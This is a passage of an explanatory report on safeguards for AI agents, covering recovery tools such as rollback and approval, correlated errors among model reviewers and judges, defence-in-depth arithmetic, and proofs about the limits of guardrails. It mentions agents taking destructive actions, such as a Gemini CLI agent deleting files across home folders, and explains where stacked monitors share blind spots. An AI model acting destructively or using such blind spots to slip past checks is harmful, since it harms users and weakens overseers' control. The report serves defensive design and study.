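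Lemkin's successful rollback may be unusual, judging by what other users report. In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) searched for public evidence of how well recovery tools had worked in 50 systems: 26 coding harnesses, 12 other agent programs and 12 research prototypes. The study defined recovery tools broadly, covering eight kinds that included sandboxes and human approval. It found 128 reports of real use, none of them from the research prototypes. Nineteen reports described a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure, while the other ten were unclear.

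| Tool | Reports | Full recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a checkpoint | 27 | 1 |
| Rollback or undo | 15 | 1 |
| Human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 |
| Logs of what the agent did | 25 | 7 |
| Retries, validation and sandboxes | 39 | 3 |

Some tools did what their designers intended and still caused harm. When a user of the coding agent Aider undid a bad edit, the undo also erased the user's own unsaved work. In Kilo Code, a revert undid the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents. A user of Gemini CLI clicked "allow always" to get past a stuck installation, and the agent then ran a command that deletes files across the user's home folders.

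The 45 failures among the 128 reports, or 35 per cent, don't show how often recovery tools fail, because for 98 of the reports the only evidence from users was GitHub issues, which people mostly write when something goes wrong. Suppose a rollback tool works 1,000 times and fails 50 times. If one in 500 successes and one in five failures lead to a public report, readers will find two successes and ten failures. The tool will seem to fail 83 per cent of the time, when its real failure rate is under 5 per cent. The reports could also understate failures, because companies have reasons to keep their worst losses private.

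The study records one result for each combination of system and tool, so the 128 reports are not a count of everything users wrote, and a widely used tool counts as much as a rarely used one. Comparisons between tools are uncertain. None of the 25 reports about logs described an outright failure, but people may mention a log mainly when it helped them find the problem.

Hapuarachchi had two AI models label the evidence and was the only person who checked every final label. The models chose the same level of evidence in 298 of 400 cases, and a further round of review settled their disagreements. Labelling errors could shift the counts somewhat, but they are a smaller concern than what people choose to report.

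Controlled tests avoid the reporting problem and suggest that recovery is hard when it depends on the model. In the benchmark *SecondChance* (2026), the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, fully recovered from errors in 16 per cent of cases without help and 27 per cent with a repair plan. With the plan, it corrected 43 per cent of the errors, so in many cases it fixed the mistake but did not complete the recovery. A database rollback relies much less on the model, because other software restores the earlier state.

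Rollback cannot undo effects outside the system that stores the checkpoint. If an agent has sent an email or paid an invoice, someone has to offset that action with a new one, such as sending a correction or requesting a refund, which Hapuarachchi calls compensation. Researchers had tested compensation on benchmarks in three prototypes, but none of the 38 harnesses and agent programs offered it for an agent's own actions. Their developers instead rely on approval and sandboxes to prevent such effects.

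## Whether a second check catches what the first one missed

Nobody can take back a sent email, so developers try to stop a wrong one before it goes out. Any single check will sometimes fail, so many products use several, such as a classifier, a reviewing model and a permission rule. How much protection the extra checks add depends on how often the checks make the same mistakes.

### The case for stacking checks

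The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. According to *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, the holes in each slice open and close at random, and harm occurs only when the holes in all the slices line up. Some holes are mistakes by frontline workers, and others are latent failures, such as poor management decisions or flawed technology, as *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations* explains.

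Engineers call this strategy defence in depth. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, AI developers adopt it because every technique has limits, and if one safeguard fails, others may still succeed. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind invokes it against misuse. They illustrate its appeal with ten techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases, far less often than a single technique that fails 1 per cent of the time.

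Dung and Mai also describe the opposite extreme, in which all ten techniques fail under exactly the same conditions. The combination then fails 10 per cent of the time, so nine of the techniques add nothing.

### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

Real checks usually share some of their misses, but not all. Suppose three checks each miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions, and any one of them can block an action. If their misses are independent, 0.1 per cent of dangerous actions (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001) get past all three. But if all three rely on the same summary of a user's mailbox, and the summary leaves out an important message, they can all approve deleting that message.

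The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, defines common-cause failures as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". Such failures can defeat the purpose of redundancy, and the nuclear industry has led the work on measuring them, according to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. One standard method, which the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, includes in its handbook, is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each check's misses comes from a cause that defeats every check at once, and that the rest occur independently. If each of n checks misses a share q of dangerous actions, the share that all of them miss is approximately

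```
βq + ((1 − β)q)^n
```

With q = 0.1 and β = 0.1, three checks together miss 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.09³, or about 1.07 per cent. This is more than ten times the 0.1 per cent that three independent checks would miss.

| Number of checks | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.00% |

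Each new check multiplies the independent part of the miss rate by 0.09 but leaves the shared part at 1 per cent. With three checks, the shared cause accounts for 93 per cent of the remaining misses. Halving β to 0.05 would lower the total miss rate for three checks to 0.59 per cent, whereas adding checks at the original β could never lower it below 1 per cent.

Extra checks also block more harmless actions. If each check independently blocks 2 per cent of them, three checks block 5.9 per cent. A check that mostly gives the same results as the others adds little protection, but it still takes time and computing power and causes false alarms.

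### How often language models make the same mistake

A common way to add a check is to have a second language model review the first one's work. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how similar models' mistakes are, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. They looked at questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly:

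| Leaderboard | Models | Pair chose the same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Choosing models from different companies made only a modest difference. After adjustment for accuracy and other features, pairs from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often on HELM and 7 points more often on Hugging Face. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A model used to grade others overrated those weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

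These percentages are not values of β. They leave out questions that only one of the two models got wrong, which are the ones where a second check would help.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, comes closer to measuring what a second check adds. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The models were wrong 32.5 per cent of the time on average, and the average correlation between two models' errors, φ, was 0.391. If two models have the same error rate q, the probability that the second is wrong when the first is wrong is

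```
q + φ(1 − q) = 0.325 + 0.391 × 0.675 = 0.59
```

A second model would therefore catch about 41 per cent of the first one's mistakes, compared with 67.5 per cent if their errors were independent.

A panel of nine models judged 1,000 pairs, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. Independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such case. Kohli calculates that the panel was equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges, and that adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above about 2.6. Differences in difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only a small part of the gap between nine judges and 2.18. But many of the pairs were ambiguous, so some of the errors may be defensible readings.

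Agreement among the models was not reliable either. They were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 29 of those. An organisation that accepted only unanimous verdicts would still accept those 29 mistakes and would have to send the other 681 pairs to someone else.

The beta-factor model fits these results only roughly. Errors common to all nine language models imply a β of about 0.16, while errors shared by a typical pair imply about 0.5. Many errors are therefore common to several language models but not to all nine. A third or fourth language model can catch some of these, so checks beyond the second help more than the beta-factor model predicts.

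Choosing a different model as the checker helps somewhat. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of two judges that differed only in their training seed correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, while those of different models correlated at 0.24 on average. If two checks each miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions, both will miss 1 per cent when their errors are independent, 3.2 per cent when the correlation is 0.24, and 4.4 per cent when it is 0.375.

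Majority voting can discard correct answers that only some of the models give. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time, so they often outvoted a model that was right. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten possible three-judge juries from its five best small models, and the best jury beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points.

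Two more capable models may share a larger fraction of their errors than two weaker ones and still be safer together. Suppose two older models are each wrong on 40 per cent of cases, and both are wrong on 20 per cent. Two newer models are each wrong on 4 per cent, and both are wrong on 3 per cent. The second newer model catches only a quarter of the first one's mistakes, compared with half for the older pair, but far fewer errors get past both.

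### When several agents check or divide the work

A checker may also help by breaking a task into parts or by spotting an error before other agents build on it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested this with 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They gave every structure the same tools and a similar total computing budget. In one structure, agents worked separately and a program joined their results without comparing them. In another, a central coordinator assigned the work and reviewed the results. The table shows how average scores changed relative to a single agent:

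| Task | Separate agents, no comparison | Central coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks | −11% | −1% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Planning in a game | −70% | −50% |

In financial analysis, a team of agents with a central coordinator scored 0.631 on average, compared with 0.349 for a single agent. The team could search more widely, with one agent studying regulatory filings while others looked elsewhere. But separate agents with no cross-checking also scored 57 per cent higher than a single agent, so most of the gain probably came from dividing the work rather than checking it.

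In the planning game, a single agent could build a wall in three steps: look up the recipe, move the materials and craft the wall. A coordinated team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although every agent could already see it. These extra steps used up a limited budget. A single agent scored 0.568. Splitting the task among separate agents lowered the score to 0.170, and adding a coordinator raised it only to 0.282.

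The study reports that errors were amplified 17.2 times with separate agents and 4.4 times with a coordinator. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. Measured by failed tasks, the typical amplification was only 1.1 to 1.3 times. A 17-fold increase in failed tasks would be impossible in the planning game, where a single agent already failed 43 per cent of the time.

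Coordination helped most when a task had parts that agents could do in parallel and a single agent often failed. It tended to make results worse when each step depended on the one before, or when a single agent already succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time. These are rough guides, because the study's formula explained only 37 per cent of the variation in performance. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and the software repair and command-line tests used just 20 tasks per combination.

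Debate between models did not reliably improve checking either. In *SLMJury*, no debate was more accurate than its strongest participant judging alone. The best debate scored 87.04 per cent, while its strongest participant scored 87.81 per cent alone.

A reviewer that runs on the same model as the agent can still be useful. In Huyut's simulated bank, such a reviewer cut rule violations from 9.6 to 6.4 per cent. It did not reduce the number of miscounted loan deadlines, and a short program that counts days would be a better check for those.

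### Whether a finite set of guardrails can cover everything

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that no number of imperfect checks can catch everything. When a journal published the paper in 2026, NIST, the US standards agency where Vassilev works, announced it as a proof that some prompt will always make an AI system disregard its rules.

Vassilev adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The main proof assumes that prompts can be any length, that computing power is unlimited and that a policy forbids infinitely many prompts. It represents the guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if given a proof it can verify.

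The argument then uses the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n". Only finitely many programs have length n or less, so the statement is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts. Suppose the checker could verify it for one of them. A search program could then try every forbidden prompt and every proof until it found such a prompt, and output it. The search program needs a fixed amount of code plus about log₂ n bits to store n, so for large n it is shorter than n. But the verified statement says that no program this short can output the prompt. This is a contradiction, so for large n the checker can't verify the statement for any forbidden prompt.

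This result does not support the conclusion about guardrails. The unprovable statement is about the length of the programs that can output a prompt, and a guardrail can block the prompt without proving that statement. For example, a policy against every prompt containing a certain phrase forbids infinitely many prompts, as the proof requires, but a simple text search enforces it perfectly.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) give a better-supported limit in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can always determine, in finite time, whether an output breaks it. For a model that can produce every possible text, a program can block all forbidden outputs and pass all permitted ones only if the policy is decidable. The core of the argument is that such a program would itself be an algorithm for deciding the policy.

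A guard can always check whether text contains a banned phrase, but it can't always determine whether a program would ever delete a file. For example, a program might run a long calculation and delete a file only if the calculation ends. The guard would have to determine whether it ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about guardrails between an agent and a computer, and adds that no finite blacklist can contain every dangerous program.

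Every guard for an undecidable policy makes infinitely many mistakes, but that does not determine how often it fails in use. A guard might be wrong only about programs longer than a billion characters, of which there are infinitely many, and its users might never submit one. Amer and colleagues prove that for any fixed pattern of use and any chosen error rate above zero, some guard blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones less often than that rate. They do not provide a general method for building such a guard.

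A low average error rate is less reassuring when someone is looking for the cases that fail. Amer and colleagues express the minimum expected loss per use as α × σ × λ, where α is the share of uses that are attacks, σ is the probability that an attack succeeds and λ is the smallest loss from a success. If one use in 10,000 is an attack, a tenth of attacks succeed and each success costs at least $1 million, the expected loss is at least $10 per use. Developers have to measure these quantities because no impossibility theorem gives their values.

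Real systems also limit the length of prompts and outputs. A fixed limit makes the number of possible texts finite, so a complete list of forbidden ones could in principle settle every case. Vassilev replies, correctly, that context windows are far too large for anyone to test every prompt, but this makes the list impractical rather than logically impossible. Even without the proof, it is sound advice to keep searching for prompts that break the guardrails, update the guardrails, limit the damage and recover quickly, as Vassilev recommends.

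### Checks that fail for different reasons

Rigid software checks avoid many of the mistakes that models share, because they do not interpret language. They have other blind spots:

| Check | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Schema or type check | A tool call has the required fields and types | A valid but wrong value, such as the wrong city |
| Permission | An account may perform an action | A permitted action that the user did not want |
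| Calculation in ordinary code | A 14-day deadline has passed | A case to which the deadline does not apply |
| Reviewing model | An action seems inconsistent with the request | A mistake that the reviewer also makes |

Model-based checks can also be unstable. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested five language-model guardrails and found that adding one harmless, irrelevant document to their input changed a noticeable share of their verdicts. A permission rule, by contrast, gives the same result regardless of which documents the harness retrieves.

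Rigid checks work best when developers can define the danger as an action. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a list of forbidden actions perfectly, without predicting what a program will do, if it observes every action and can stop each one before it happens. A database that blocks deletions is one example. The guarantee does not cover harm that depends on the content of a permitted action. If an agent is allowed to send email, a permission rule cannot detect a message that gives a customer false advice, but a reviewing model might.

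A weak check that fails for different reasons can therefore help more than a strong one that misses the same actions as the others. In the earlier example, two checks with β = 0.1 together missed 1.81 per cent of dangerous actions. Adding a third check of the same kind lowers this to 1.07 per cent. Adding instead a check that misses 30 per cent, independently of the other two, lowers it to 0.54 per cent. Dung and Mai similarly argue that researchers should often favour safety techniques with unusual failure conditions over more reliable ones that fail together.

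Two checks can fail for the same reason even if they use different kinds of software. For example, a permission rule and a reviewing model can both fail if an engineer has labelled a live database as a test copy. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends that safeguards have partly independent observations, models and authority. For an email agent, one check could count the messages directly in the mailbox instead of trusting the agent's summary. Another could run outside the harness, with its own power to block the deletion.

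Developers can measure how often two checks miss the same dangerous actions by running both on a set of actions known to be dangerous. If each check misses 20 out of 200 and their misses are independent, about two actions should get past both. If nine do, the second check catches only 11 of the 20 that the first one missed. This test covers only the dangers that the developers thought to include, and the checks may share more of their misses on other dangers.
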